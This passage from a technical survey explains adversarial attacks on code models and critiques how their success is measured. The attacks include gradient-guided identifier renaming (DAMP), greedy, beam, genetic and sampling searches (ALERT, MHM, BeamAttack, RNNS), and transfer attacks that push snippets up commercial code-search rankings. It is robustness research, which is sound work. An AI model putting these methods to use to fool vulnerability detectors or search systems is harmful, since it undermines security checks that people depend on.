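| Returns the number of items in the file | No | 7/8, 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 | 84 |

An attack counts as a success if a renaming makes the model switch from the reference wording to "Return the count of items in this list", even though the new summary is correct. Making the model write "file" instead of "list" counts as a failure, although the summary is now false. Du and colleagues interpret a score of 0 as no match with the reference at all, and they describe the summaries produced under attack as completely irrelevant. The paraphrase in the table shares five of its eight words with the reference.

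Some programs smooth BLEU by adding a small amount to the counts, so that an output with no four-word match no longer scores 0. This makes the criterion much harder to meet, so success rates aren't comparable between papers that use different versions of BLEU.

Duan and colleagues attack only functions whose original summary scores above 0. Without this rule, many summaries would count as successes before the attack had changed anything. But a summary can meet the rule by sharing a single four-word phrase with the reference, and the attack then succeeds if it changes one word of that phrase.

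Du and colleagues report average attack success rates of 52.25% for summarization, 24.39% for clone detection and 22.62% for vulnerability detection, and conclude that models are less robust when they generate text. The criterion may also account for some of this gap, because an attack on a classifier has to make it choose the wrong label, whereas an attack on a summarizer only has to remove the last four-word match with the reference summary.

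Another reason attacks on code summarization succeed may be that they remove names a human would also need to write the summary. In one experiment, changing only the method's name and parameters reduced BLEU-4 to 0 for up to 88.81% of functions, compared with 27% to 35% for changing identifiers in other kinds of statement under the same settings. In vulnerability detection, changing the method's name and parameters had no such outsized effect.

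The simplest alternative is the relative drop in BLEU, which is the fall in the score divided by the score before the attack. Jha and Reddy report that their token-replacement attack cut BLEU for summaries by almost 50%. This measure captures partial losses, but it still penalises correct paraphrases. Because it is an average, it doesn't show whether every summary became somewhat worse or half of them became much worse.

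Embedding similarity compares vectors that a language model computes for the two texts, so it can score "count" and "number" as close, but it makes other kinds of mistakes. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) used it to compare function names before and after small changes, and reported a similarity of only 0.21 between `interperse` and `intErpErse`, which differ only in capitalization. Conversely, "sorts in ascending order" and "sorts in descending order" are likely to have similar vectors, although at most one of them can describe a given function.

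Human judges can read the code and decide whether the summary is accurate, which is what matters. They are slow and expensive, so they can usually check only a sample. A language model can judge every summary, but deceptive names in the code may mislead it as well as the target model. Showing the judge the original code instead of the rewritten version reduces this risk. Researchers should still compare a sample of its verdicts with human ones.

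### Pass rates for generated code

Generated code is easier to judge because the experimenter can run it against unit tests. Pass@1 is the probability that a single answer passes all the tests for a problem, averaged over the problems. If 7 of a model's 10 answers to a problem pass, its estimated pass@1 on that problem is 0.7. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* answers passes.

Wang and colleagues extended this measure to rewritten prompts. Their benchmark, ReCode, changes the English description in the prompt, the function's name, the layout, or the code that the model has to complete. Only some of these changes are semantics-preserving transformations of code, such as replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop. For each type of change, a program creates *s* random variants of the prompt. With one answer per variant, robust pass is the share of problems for which the model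 passes on all *s* of them. Robust drop gives the loss as a proportion of the original score:

robust drop = (pass@1 − robust pass) / pass@1

The model produces *n* answers for each variant. Wang and colleagues put the first answers to all the variants in one group, the second answers in another, and so on. They count a group as correct only if every answer in it passes, then apply the usual pass@*k* formula to the groups.

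A model can also fail on the original prompt and succeed on a variant. Wang and colleagues therefore defined robust relative as the share of problems where the model solves the original prompt but fails on at least one variant, or fails on the original but solves at least one variant.

The strongest model in their experiments, CodeGen-16B-mono, dates from 2022. Their published fractions translate into the following approximate counts for the 164 problems of HumanEval:

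| What changed | Solved originally | Solved on every variant | Lost on some variant | Gained on some variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English description | 50 | 21 | 29 | 29 |
| Function name | 50 | 35 | 15 | 17 |
| Code to be completed | 90 | 26 | 64 | 13 |
| Layout | 90 | 58 | 32 | 9 |

(The last two columns assume that the model also solved the original version of any problem it solved on every variant. The original counts differ because the lower two rows give the model half of the solution.)

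The 58% robust drop for changed descriptions may overstate the damage, because the model gained about as many problems on some variant as it lost on another. Many of these problems seem to be at the edge of its ability, where almost any rewording can change the result in either direction. When the code was changed instead, the model lost about five problems for each one it gained.

The model also had more chances to fail than the setting *s* = 5 suggests. To count as robust to changes in the description, it had to pass on five variants for each of ten types of change, or up to 50 prompts. Some of these prompts may have changed the task itself. Five annotators compared samples of original and changed prompts, and a majority judged the meaning exactly preserved in 90% of the pairs. If each variant independently has a one in ten chance of changing the meaning, 41% of groups of five will contain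 at least one that does. A measure that requires success on every variant is especially sensitive to such changes in meaning.

### Failures that come from repeated tries

The same arithmetic applies to the model's randomness. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different programs. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a study of security flaws in generated C++ code, uses three answers per task and warns that a single answer may misrepresent a model.

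Suppose that a model solves a problem in 90% of runs and that rewriting the prompt has no effect. If the runs are independent, it passes on all five variants with probability 0.9^5, or 59%. The robust drop is therefore 34%, all of it from random variation between runs. With ten variants, the number used in *CodeFort* (2024), a study of training methods for code generation, the robust pass falls to 35% and the drop rises to 61%. This variation also inflates robust relative, since with five variants the result would appear to change on about 47% of such problems.

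This is a selection effect, because the measure picks the worst of several results. The effect is stronger when an attack keeps searching until it finds a failure. After 20 useless rewrites, the chance of at least one failure is 88%. Fine-tuned classifiers such as CodeBERT normally return the same label for the same text every time, so this randomness cannot explain Strike's results. Such randomness is a serious problem with prompted language models.

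| Control | What it corrects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic decoding | Different answers to the same prompt | Whether the result holds when the model samples its answers |
| Repeated runs on the original and the variant | Failures caused by one unlucky run | Whether the search works better than random rewriting |
| Random rewrites with an equal query budget | Successes due to the number of tries | Whether the variants found fail reliably |

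Deterministic decoding usually means greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token. Wang and colleagues used it for their main results, so the 34% calculated above does not explain the drops they measured. With greedy decoding, a changed result must come from the changed prompt. But each new variant gives the model another chance to fail a borderline problem, so the robust drop grows with *s*. Wang and colleagues found this growth for every value of *s* up to ten and recommend five as a compromise between the strength of the attack and the computation it requires.

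Repeated runs show how often the model fails on a variant. These must be new runs, because the search chose the variant after the model failed on it once. If the model normally passes 90% of the time, it should pass about nine of ten new runs on a harmless variant. The original program needs repeated runs too, since it may have been included after a single lucky pass.

To measure how much the search contributes, an attack can be compared with a baseline that uses the same transformations and number of queries but chooses each rewrite at random, ignoring the model's outputs. If the baseline succeeds on 80% of inputs and the attack on 85%, the search adds only five percentage points. Duan and colleagues compare Strike with four other attacks, each run at its recommended settings, but this does not show how well 1,505 random rewrites per function would have done.

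An even simpler baseline repeats the original input. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) used it to test an attack on language models that solve mathematics problems. Asking the original question as many times as the attack queried the model raised the failure rate, but the attack raised it further for both models and both sets of problems. When the researchers ran each failing variant five more times, the failure rate stayed high. Repetition alone therefore did not explain these failures. Few attacks on code models have been tested as directly.

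### Worst-case and average-case robustness

Worst-case robustness is the share of inputs on which the model is right for every permitted variant. Average-case robustness is the model's expected accuracy on a variant drawn at random by a stated procedure. If every function has 100 variants and the model is wrong on exactly one variant of each, its average-case robustness is 99% and its worst-case robustness is 0%.

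Claims about security depend on the worst case, because an adversary can submit whichever variant works. A successful attack proves that there is a variant on which the model fails. Proving that there is none requires an exhaustive check or a mathematical proof, since a failed attack may have missed variants it never tried. The success rate within a fixed number of queries shows only what an attacker can achieve with that method and that many queries.

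A company that wants to know whether a model will work on its own code, with its own naming habits, needs the model's average result across variants. The selection effect does not distort this average, because a model that passes 90% of the time averages 90% over five variants or fifty. The average does depend on how the experimenter samples the variants, and random strings as names are a poor test of how the model handles another team's conventions.

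ReCode's robust pass measures the average case when *s* = 1 and moves towards the worst case as *s* grows, but it covers only the variants that the experimenter randomly drew. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) also reports a less strict measure that requires success on only some of five variants. The example model that passes 90% of the time would score 92% if four passes out of five were required, compared with 59% if all five were, so the same model can look robust or fragile depending on this choice.

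*Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs* (2025) also averages over variants, but it estimates the probability that a rewrite changes at least one of several quality scores for the output. Renaming identifiers tended to change the scores most often. The estimated probability measures instability rather than harm, because a changed score may be an improvement. Adding more scores can only raise it.

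An average can also give a lower limit on the damage an adversary could do. Mahmud and colleagues compare repeated runs of coding agents on original and randomly rewritten repositories, and argue that an attacker guided by the agent's results could do at least as much harm as random rewriting.

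## Choosing new names with the model's gradients

An attacker who renames identifiers has to decide which ones to change and what to call them. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, write this as an optimization problem. Among all permitted rewrites *q* of a program *x* with correct answer *y*, the attacker looks for the one that maximizes

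*L*(*w*, *q*(*x*), *y*)

Here *w* stands for the model's weights, which stay fixed, and *L* is the loss, the same measure of error that training reduces.

The number of possible renamings makes the search difficult. Suppose a function has six identifiers, each with a pool of 30 candidate names. Each identifier can keep its name or take a new one, which gives it 31 options, so the function has 31^6, or about 890 million, versions. A model that handles a thousand versions per second would need about ten days to go through them. If the attacker may rename only one identifier, there are 180 variants, and an exhaustive search is easy. But a pool of 30 is small compared with the input vocabulary of Ramakrishnan and colleagues' models, which has 15,000 tokens. Choosing one of those tokens for each of the six identifiers gives about 10^25 combinations.

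They also prove that finding the best sequence of transformations is PSPACE-hard, and nobody knows an efficient general method for PSPACE-hard problems. The proof relies on an artificial transformation that simulates a set of simple machines, so it is little evidence of how hard renaming is.

### One step of DAMP

Yefet and colleagues call their attack Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs (DAMP). It holds the model's weights constant and adjusts the program, whereas training adjusts the weights to fit the programs.

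A model looks up a name by its position in the vocabulary, which can't change by a small amount, so the loss has no gradient with respect to it. DAMP therefore represents the name as a one-hot vector *v*, with a 1 for the current name and a 0 for every other name in the vocabulary. Multiplying *v* by the model's table of embeddings (the vectors that represent names inside the network) gives the same result as the lookup, but the loss now has a gradient with respect to every entry of *v*.

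1. The attacker picks one local variable and, for a targeted attack, a wrong label *y*_bad.
2. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient of the loss *J* with respect to *v*.
3. A targeted attack moves against the gradient, to make the wrong label more likely: *v*′ = *v* − *η*∇*J*(*y*_bad). An untargeted attack moves along the gradient of the loss for the correct label: *v*′ = *v* + *η*∇*J*(*y*). The number *η* sets the size of the step.
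4. The result is no longer one-hot. DAMP projects it back to a valid name by taking the largest entry.
5. DAMP renames the variable everywhere, provided the new name isn't already in use, and runs the model. If the output is still not the desired one, the process starts again from the new name.

Invented numbers for a vocabulary of three names show the arithmetic for a targeted attack with the target `contains`:

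| Name | *v* | Gradient | *v*′ with *η* = 1 | *v*′ with *η* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `array` (current) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| `ttypes` | 0 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| `count` | 0 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

DAMP renames `array` to `ttypes` with the larger step. The smaller step leaves the current name with the largest entry, so the name doesn't change. Small steps that work for pixels therefore have no effect here.

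A single backward pass scores the whole vocabulary, which is the main advantage over trying names one by one. If a variable occurs five times, the attacker adds up the gradients from all five occurrences because they must change together.

The best-scoring name often fails, so DAMP can try several of the top names and take several steps. Against code2vec, Yefet and colleagues tried the top two names at each of two steps, and the search took a few seconds at most. The final program differs from the original only in the name of one variable, however many steps the search takes.

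DAMP can also leave every existing name unchanged and instead declare an unused variable with a random name at the end of the method, then optimize that name.

### Success rates of DAMP

Yefet and colleagues attacked code2vec and two graph neural networks, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, using only inputs that each model had answered correctly before the attack. The two graph networks represent a program as a graph of connected elements and fill a blank in C# code with one of two to five variables. When attacking them, DAMP always renamed a variable that was neither the right answer nor the target. Because these networks process names character by character, DAMP optimized characters, which produced names such as `scsqbhj`.

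| Model and attack | DAMP | Search without gradients |
|---|---|---|
| code2vec, renaming, untargeted | 94.0% | 65.9% (random names) |
| code2vec, unused variable, untargeted | 78.2% | 45.1% (random names) |
| code2vec, renaming, targeted, mean of ten labels | 38.5% | 28.2% (name statistics) |
| GGNN, renaming, untargeted | 42.0% | 3.8% (random characters) |
| GGNN, renaming, targeted | 31.0% | 2.2% (random characters) |
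| GNN-FiLM, renaming, untargeted | 16.5% | 4.4% (random characters) |
| GNN-FiLM, renaming, targeted | 12.4% | 3.8% (random characters) |

The methods in the last column had the same number of tries as DAMP, a baseline that many later attacks lack. Random names from the vocabulary already fooled code2vec about two times in three, so the gradients added 28 percentage points to reach DAMP's 94%. Code2vec chooses among about 200,000 method names, and any change of label counts as a success, even to a near-synonym. The gradients made far more difference on GGNN, where random characters almost never worked.

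Yefet and colleagues tested targeted attacks with ten randomly chosen target labels. The 89% they report is for `mergeFrom`, the label with the best result. The rate was 17% for `clear` and averaged about 39% over the ten labels. For four of the ten, a method without gradients did better. For each variable name, it calculates what share of the name's occurrences in the training data fall under the target label, then picks the name with the highest share. An attacker who has the training data but not the model can use this method.

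Adding an unused variable works less often than renaming an existing one. Yefet and colleagues suggest that this is because the new variable appears in only one place, while a renamed variable changes the input wherever it occurs. Occasionally, the same declaration works in several programs. Adding `int introsorter = 0;` to one method that reverses an array and another that searches a list made code2vec predict `sort` with 100% probability for both.

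### Optimizing the sites as well

DAMP optimizes the new name but has no rule for choosing which variable to rename. Ramakrishnan and colleagues apply a similar gradient step to other places where an attacker can put any token, such as the text of an inserted print statement, but they choose the place at random. *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021) also optimizes the choice of place.

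They treat a program as a series of tokens *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ, each written as a one-hot vector. For each position *i*, a switch *z*ᵢ is 1 if the attacker changes the token there and 0 otherwise, and a one-hot vector *u*ᵢ holds the replacement. The token at position *i* in the rewritten program is then

*P*′ᵢ = (1 − *z*ᵢ)*P*ᵢ + *z*ᵢ*u*ᵢ

The attacker may change at most *k* sites. All occurrences of a variable switch together and form one site.

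Switches that are either 0 or 1 have no useful gradient, so Srikant and colleagues let *z*ᵢ and the entries of *u*ᵢ take any value from 0 to 1. At *z*ᵢ = 0.4, the model receives a blend of 60% of the old token and 40% of the new one. No program corresponds to this blend, but the attacker can still run the model on it and compute a gradient. The method is projected gradient descent, which moves the values after each gradient step to the nearest ones that satisfy the constraints. The entries of each *u*ᵢ must add up to 1, and the switches must add up to no more than *k*. Finally, the attacker treats the values as probabilities and samples an actual program from them.

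Updating the sites and replacements at the same time tended to get stuck in poor solutions. Srikant and colleagues therefore also alternate, improving the sites while the replacements stay fixed and then the reverse. An alternating round takes about twice as much computation, but three rounds were enough, compared with ten for the simultaneous version.

They also found that the loss is jagged, so the gradient at one point can differ greatly from the gradient a tiny distance away. Randomized smoothing replaces the loss at each point with its average over small random shifts from that point. They used ten shifts per step, each scaled by 0.01, and in practice shifted only the replacements.

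The experiments used a sequence-to-sequence model, which takes a function as a series of tokens and produces its name as another series. The attack success rate here is the share of tokens in the name that the attack makes wrong, measured on functions whose whole name the model predicted correctly before the attack. If `set_item` turns into `get_item`, the rate for that function is 50%, but the same change would be a full success under DAMP's measure.

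| Attack | Python, *k* = 1 | Python, *k* = 5 | Java, *k* = 1 | Java, *k* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sites (Ramakrishnan and colleagues) | 19.87% | 37.50% | 22.93% | 33.16% |
| Optimized sites, alternating | 23.16% | 43.53% | 25.95% | 33.41% |
| The same with smoothing | 30.25% | 51.68% | 29.08% | 40.53% |

Srikant and colleagues report a 52% improvement over the earlier attack in their abstract, which is the relative gain for Python with one site. The relative gains in the other three settings were 38%, 27% and 22%. Smoothing contributed more than the choice of sites in every setting, and for Java with five sites, choosing them well added only a quarter of a percentage point. In one example, a Python method called `__call__`, the optimizer without smoothing renamed the parameter `*a` to `*copies`, and the model still predicted `call`. With smoothing, the optimizer chose `*datetime`,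 and the model predicted `create`.

Random changes at random sites had a success rate of exactly 0% in all four settings. This calls for caution because it is hard to reconcile with Ramakrishnan and colleagues' results. They lowered a similar model's F1 score from 34.3 to 29.3 with random replacements on Python data from the same source, although they kept the most damaging of several transformations for each function.

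The other problem is that the six permitted transformations include two that don't always preserve behaviour: renaming Python parameters and inserting print statements. Without the print statements, the best attack still had a success rate of 26.46% with one site and 51.24% with five.

### Where a first-order estimate goes wrong

All these attacks rank names by a first-order estimate. If *e* is the embedding of the current name, *e*′ that of a candidate and *g* the gradient at *e*, then

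*L*(*e*′) − *L*(*e*) ≈ (*e*′ − *e*) · *g*

This estimate is accurate when *e*′ is very close to *e*. An attacker on an image model can make the step as small as needed, but the distance between two names is fixed, and the loss may curve along the way. Suppose the loss on the straight line from the old name (*t* = 0) to the new one (*t* = 1) is 1 + 2*t* − 3*t*². The slope at the start is 2, so the estimate predicts that the loss will rise from 1 to 3, but it falls to 0, and the model becomes more certain of the correct answer. The loss rises for the first third of the way, but the attacker can't use that rise because there are no names in that stretch.

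The estimate also adds up the effects of several renamings as if they were independent. Suppose a model predicts `sort` if the code has a variable called `sorted` or `swap`. When both are present, renaming only one doesn't change the prediction, so both may have gradients close to zero, although renaming both would change it. Two renamings that each raise the loss can also cancel each other out.

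Relaxation has a related weakness. The best blend of tokens may lie between several programs that are all weak attacks, and the attacker only finds this out after sampling one of them.

The usual remedy is to use the gradient to shortlist names and then run the model on the real program. DAMP does this after every step. *Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs its gradient attack for five rounds and keeps the best version, or the original if none is better.

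### White-box attacks when the target gives no gradients

Companies that offer a code model as a service return text, labels or embeddings, but no gradients. A gradient-based attacker therefore has to use a transfer attack, which creates adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. In 2020, Yefet and colleagues found no significant evidence that their examples transferred between models trained on the same data, for instance from GNN-FiLM to GGNN.

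Wang and colleagues obtained much better transfer in code search. A search model turns the query and each piece of code into vectors and ranks the code by similarity to the query. The attacker renames identifiers in an irrelevant snippet to push it up the ranking. To choose the new names, Wang and colleagues computed gradients on CodeT5+, an open model with 110 million parameters, and added a bonus for names that resemble words in the query. When they tested the snippets on Voyage-code-3, a closed commercial model, similarity to the query rose for 98.96% of 10,000 Python snippets.

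The damage to search results depends on how many such snippets there are. When Wang and colleagues rewrote 10% of the irrelevant snippets to match each query, each query faced about 50 snippets aimed at it, and Voyage-code-3's mean reciprocal rank fell from 87.06 to 9.52. A score of 100 means the right snippet always comes first. In a shared collection of 500 snippets with only one aimed at each of 20 queries, the score of another large model, Nomic-embed-code, fell from 81.2 to 66.8, and the right snippet stayed in the top five as often as before.

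Gradients explain only part of this success. Without them, the attack picks names close to the words of the query, and it raised similarity on Nomic-embed-code by an average of 35.35 points instead of 39.25. With gradients but no bonus for query words, the average rise was 22.68 points. Wang and colleagues leave open why this attack transfers when Yefet and colleagues' did not, but it may be because names that match the query are likely to score well with any search model.

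The gradients mattered more when language models did the searching. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro had to find the Python function that fitted a description, and Wang and colleagues replaced two of the wrong candidates with rewritten ones. When they used gradients to choose the new names, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell from 96% to 81% and Gemini-3.1-Pro's from 95% to 79%. Without gradients, accuracy fell only to 87% and 88%, respectively.

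White-box attacks are also useful to people who have the weights, such as a company testing its own vulnerability detector before release or a researcher studying an open model. Gradients let them search a vocabulary of thousands of names with only a few passes through the network. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments, a gradient-chosen name for a single parameter lowered a model's F1 score by 3.0 points, compared with 0.3 for a random name, so a test with random names would have missed most of the weakness. Gradient attacks are also fast enough for adversarial training, which needs new adversarial examples throughout. But the method works only for choosing tokens. Yefet and colleagues point out that there is no gradient for swapping two statements, even with full access to the model.

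## Choosing new names by querying the model

An attacker who cannot compute gradients can still try a new name, query the model and see whether its confidence in the correct answer falls. The published attacks generally rely on these confidence scores and differ mainly in how they decide what to try next.

### Greedy replacement in order of importance

The simplest search renames one variable at a time and keeps whichever name hurts the model most. It starts with the variables that seem to matter most to the prediction. ALERT, the attack presented in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, measures this by hiding each occurrence of a variable in turn:

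importance = Σ (*p* − *p*ᵢ)

Here *p* is the model's confidence in the correct label for the original program, and *p*ᵢ is its confidence when a marker for "unknown" replaces occurrence *i*. A variable that occurs four times, with a drop of 0.03 each time, scores 0.12 and comes before a variable that occurs once with a drop of 0.10. The greedy search then works as follows:

1. Sort the variables by importance.
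2. Take the next variable and query the model with each name in its candidate pool. ALERT uses up to 30 names that fit the surrounding code.
3. If any variant changes the label, stop and return it.
4. Otherwise, keep the variant with the lowest confidence and go back to step 2.
5. Give up when no variables are left.

With *m* variables and 30 names for each, the search needs at most 30*m* queries, plus those for the ranking. WIR-Random is similar but draws its candidate names at random. ACCENT, from *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation*, limits the candidates for each identifier to the *K* names nearest to it in an embedding space (*K* = 5 in the original version). It finds the best candidate for each identifier, then makes the replacements in ranked order.

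### A local optimum

Greedy search never changes a name after choosing it, which can make it fail, as the invented scores below show. Each score is a detector's confidence that a function is vulnerable, and the label changes when the score falls below 0.50. The function has two variables, `len` and `buf`, with three candidate names each.

| | `buf` kept | `data` | `tmp` | `queue` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
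| `len` kept | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| `size` | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| `count` | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| `total` | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Suppose that hiding `len` lowers the confidence more than hiding `buf`, so the search begins with `len`. It renames `len` to `size`, which lowers the confidence to 0.70, and then `buf` to `queue`, which lowers it to 0.66. No variables are left to rename. This is a local optimum because changing either name alone would raise the confidence, but changing both, to `count` and `tmp`, would have succeeded.

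A beam search of width two keeps the two best variants after each step. After renaming `len`, it keeps the variants that use `size` and `count`. It then tries the three names for `buf` with `size`, and none changes the label. Next it tries `data` and `tmp` with `count`, and `tmp` changes the label.

| Queries | Greedy | Beam of width two |
|---|---|---|
| Original program and ranking of two variables | 3 | 3 |
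| Names for `len` | 3 | 3 |
| Names for `buf` | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 9 | 11 |
| Result | Fails at 0.66 | Succeeds at 0.45 |

Two more queries were enough here. A wider beam requires more queries and can still miss the answer. If `count` had scored 0.83 on its own, it would have been the worst of the three names, and the beam would have dropped it.

### Accepting a worse name

Another way out of a local optimum is to accept a change that makes the attack temporarily worse. The Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM) does this at random. In each iteration, it picks a variable, proposes a new name and decides whether to accept the change. Its name comes from Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a general method for visiting possible states in proportion to a chosen weight *w*. The general rule accepts a move from program *x* to program *x*′ with probability

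min(1, [*w*(*x*′) × *g*(*x* | *x*′)] / [*w*(*x*) × *g*(*x*′ | *x*)])

where *g*(*x*′ | *x*) is the probability of proposing *x*′ from *x*. If a move and its reverse are equally likely to come up, the two *g* terms cancel. A natural weight for an attack is 1 − *p*, which is large when the model has little confidence in the correct label. The rule then becomes

min(1, (1 − *p*′) / (1 − *p*))

The sampler always accepts a name that lowers the confidence. It accepts one that raises the confidence from 0.90 to 0.95 with probability 0.05/0.10, or 50%. In the example above, replacing `size` with `count` while `buf` is called `queue` raises the confidence from 0.66 to 0.67. The sampler accepts this change with probability 0.33/0.34, or 97%. If it does, a later proposal of `tmp` would change the label.

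The drawback of proposing names at random is that many of them do not help the attack. Du and colleagues allowed MHM 100 iterations with 30 candidate names each, or up to 3,000 trial names per program.

Strike, the 2026 attack discussed earlier, accepts worse names without relying on chance. At each step, Duan and colleagues choose the renaming that lowers the attack's score most. If no renaming lowers it, they still make the best available change, but a counter limits how many such steps the search may take.

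### ALERT's genetic algorithm

If ALERT's greedy search fails, ALERT switches to a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of variants and combines them. Each variant is a list of pairs, such as ⟨`len`: `size`, `buf`: `buf`⟩, where `len` becomes `size` and `buf` keeps its name.

1. For each variable, create a variant that changes only this variable, to the name the greedy search chose for it. The population therefore has as many members as there are variables.
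2. Create 64 new variants. With probability 0.7, make a new one by crossover, which takes the pairs up to a random position from one parent and the rest from another. Otherwise, mutate a parent by giving one random variable a random name from its pool.
3. Score every variant by its fitness, which is the model's confidence on the original program minus its confidence on the variant.
4. Keep the fittest variants from the old and new ones together, so that the population stays the same size.
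5. Repeat for ten rounds or five times the number of variables, whichever is larger, and return the fittest variant.

In the example, the population starts with one variant that uses `size` and another that uses `queue`. Crossover can combine them into the greedy result, at 0.66. A mutation can then replace `size` with `count`, and the resulting variant, at 0.67, can survive as the second member of the population. Another mutation, from `queue` to `tmp`, then succeeds.

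For a function with ten variables, this process can generate 50 × 64 = 3,200 variants. The genetic stage raised ALERT's average success rate from 34.30% to 39.06% on CodeBERT and from 42.17% to 48.79% on GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also takes the program's data flow as input. It also nearly tripled the number of queries. Greedy search alone needed 82.57% fewer queries than MHM, while the full attack needed 49.62% fewer.

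### BeamAttack

Du and colleagues combined beam search with a different way of choosing which names to change first. They had noticed that success depends on the kind of statement an identifier appears in. When they used MHM to rename up to three identifiers from `for` statements, the attack succeeded against CodeBERT on 26.05% of clone pairs, compared with 11.26% for identifiers from `return` statements.

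Part of that gap probably reflects how many identifiers each statement contains. With one renaming allowed, the rates were 16.11% and 11.08%. Allowing three renamings hardly helped with `return` statements, presumably because most have few identifiers to rename. The two rates also come from different sets of programs, since only 741 of the 4,000 clone examples had a `for` statement to attack.

Their attack, BeamAttack, works as follows:

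1. Group the identifiers by statement type. For clone detection, the order of the groups is `for`, `if`, `try`, method names and parameters, `throw`, `return`, and everything else.
2. For every variant in the beam and every identifier in the current group, have CodeBERT suggest 30 names that fit the code as it now stands. Query the target with each name and keep the one that lowers its confidence most.
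3. Keep the *k* best variants among the old and new ones. The width *k* is 2 for clone detection, 3 for vulnerability detection and 5 for summarization.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the beam stops changing or the group reaches its limit. The limit is the number of identifiers in the group times a weight, which is 1 for the most promising group and lower for the others.
5. Move to the next group. After the last one, search once more over all the identifiers already renamed, because a name that was a poor choice earlier may now work.

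BeamAttack stops as soon as a variant succeeds. Du and colleagues compared it with ALERT in 18 experiments, covering three models and two datasets for each of three tasks. BeamAttack had the higher success rate every time, by a relative 20.85% on average, and used 1,690 queries to ALERT's 1,920. They had chosen the order of statement types using results on some of the same test data, but BeamAttack also had the higher success rate on the three datasets they had not used for this, though sometimes by very little. On the Java part of Juliet, BeamAttack fooled CodeBERT on 0.17% of functions and ALERT fooled it on 0.14%, a difference of about one function.

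### Predicting which names are worth a query

All the searches so far query the target to test whether a name is good. *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reduces wasted queries by predicting which names will be good. Its attack, RNNS, collects a large pool of variable names from real code and turns each into a vector with an encoder *E*, a separate network trained on CodeSearchNet. Comparing these vectors requires no queries to the target.

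To decide which variable to attack first, RNNS replaces each one with 16 fixed short names and measures how much the model's probabilities vary. It starts with the variable that causes the most variation. For each variable, it then runs up to six rounds:

1. Compute the last useful change of direction, Δ = *E*(current best name) − *E*(previous best name).
2. Update a running average of these changes, *s* ← (1 − *α*)*s* + *α*Δ, with *α* = 0.2.
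3. Set the search point to *E*(current best name) + *s*.
4. Query the target with the 60 permitted names nearest to this point, and adopt a name whenever it sets a new low for the model's confidence in the correct label.

In two dimensions, suppose the best name moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5). If *s* was zero, it becomes (0.2, 0.1), and the next search point is (1.2, 0.6), a little further in the direction of that move. If none of the 60 names there helps, *s* grows to (0.36, 0.18) and the search moves on to (1.36, 0.68). Each new name must be similar in meaning to the original and differ from it in length by fewer than four characters. RNNS never accepts a worse name, so it can still get stuck at a local optimum.

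ITGen, from *Iterative Generation of Adversarial Example for Deep Code Models* (2025), also learns from failed attempts. It describes each variant as a series of bits and uses Bayesian optimization to choose which variant to try next. The earlier example would need six bits, one for each possible renaming. The first three would stand for the names of `len` and the last three for those of `buf`, so the combination of `count` and `tmp` would be 010 010.

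Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores observed so far and uses it to estimate each untested variant's score and the uncertainty of that estimate. Suppose the estimated confidence is 0.66 ± 0.03 for `count` with `data`, and 0.68 ± 0.20 for `count` with `tmp`. A common rule is to subtract the uncertainty from the estimate, which gives 0.63 and 0.48. The attacker therefore tests the second variant, because it has a better chance of a very low confidence even though its estimate is slightly worse. The attacker then updates the statistical model with the observed score. Greedy search doesn't use the scores of rejected names to choose later ones.

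ADVSEL is a filter that an attacker can add to an existing attack. It uses attention, the weights that control how strongly a network draws on each token when it processes the others. *AACEGEN Attention Guided Adversarial Code Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2024) had used attention to find the parts of a program worth changing. *Cost-effective adversarial attacks against Code LLM with model attention* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared successful and failed rewrites on two code models and found that the successful ones shifted the model's attention substantially, and that the direction of the shift was critical. ADVSEL therefore uses two proxy models, one to estimate how far a rewrite would shift the target's attention and the other to estimate whether the shift leads towards a wrong answer. The attacker sends the target only the rewrites that look promising.

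### Five attacks compared in 2023

Du and colleagues used more than 100 million queries to run five attacks on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, another encoder-decoder model. Four of the attacks rename identifiers, and the fifth, StyleTransfer, tries up to 500 structural rewrites, such as exchanging `for` and `while` loops. The table gives success rates averaged over the three models, with the average number of queries in brackets.

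| Attack | Candidate names | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection | Summarization | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | Random | 45.6% (1,988) | 37.3% (2,274) | 90.6% (580) | 57.8% (1,614) |
| WIR-Random | Random | 33.6% (252) | 17.8% (279) | 64.9% (109) | 38.8% (213) |
| ACCENT | Nearest in embedding space | 32.3% (186) | 30.4% (240) | 46.6% (53) | 36.4% (160) |
| ALERT | Suited to the context | 10.1% (2,470) | 8.8% (2,703) | 42.2% (664) | 20.3% (1,946) |
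| StyleTransfer | None | 0.5% (498) | 18.9% (413) | 17.0% (426) | 12.1% (446) |

Du and colleagues conclude that higher success generally requires more queries. Consistent with this, MHM's success rate was 19 percentage points higher than WIR-Random's, and it used about 7.6 times as many queries. But ALERT used the most queries and had the second-lowest success rate.

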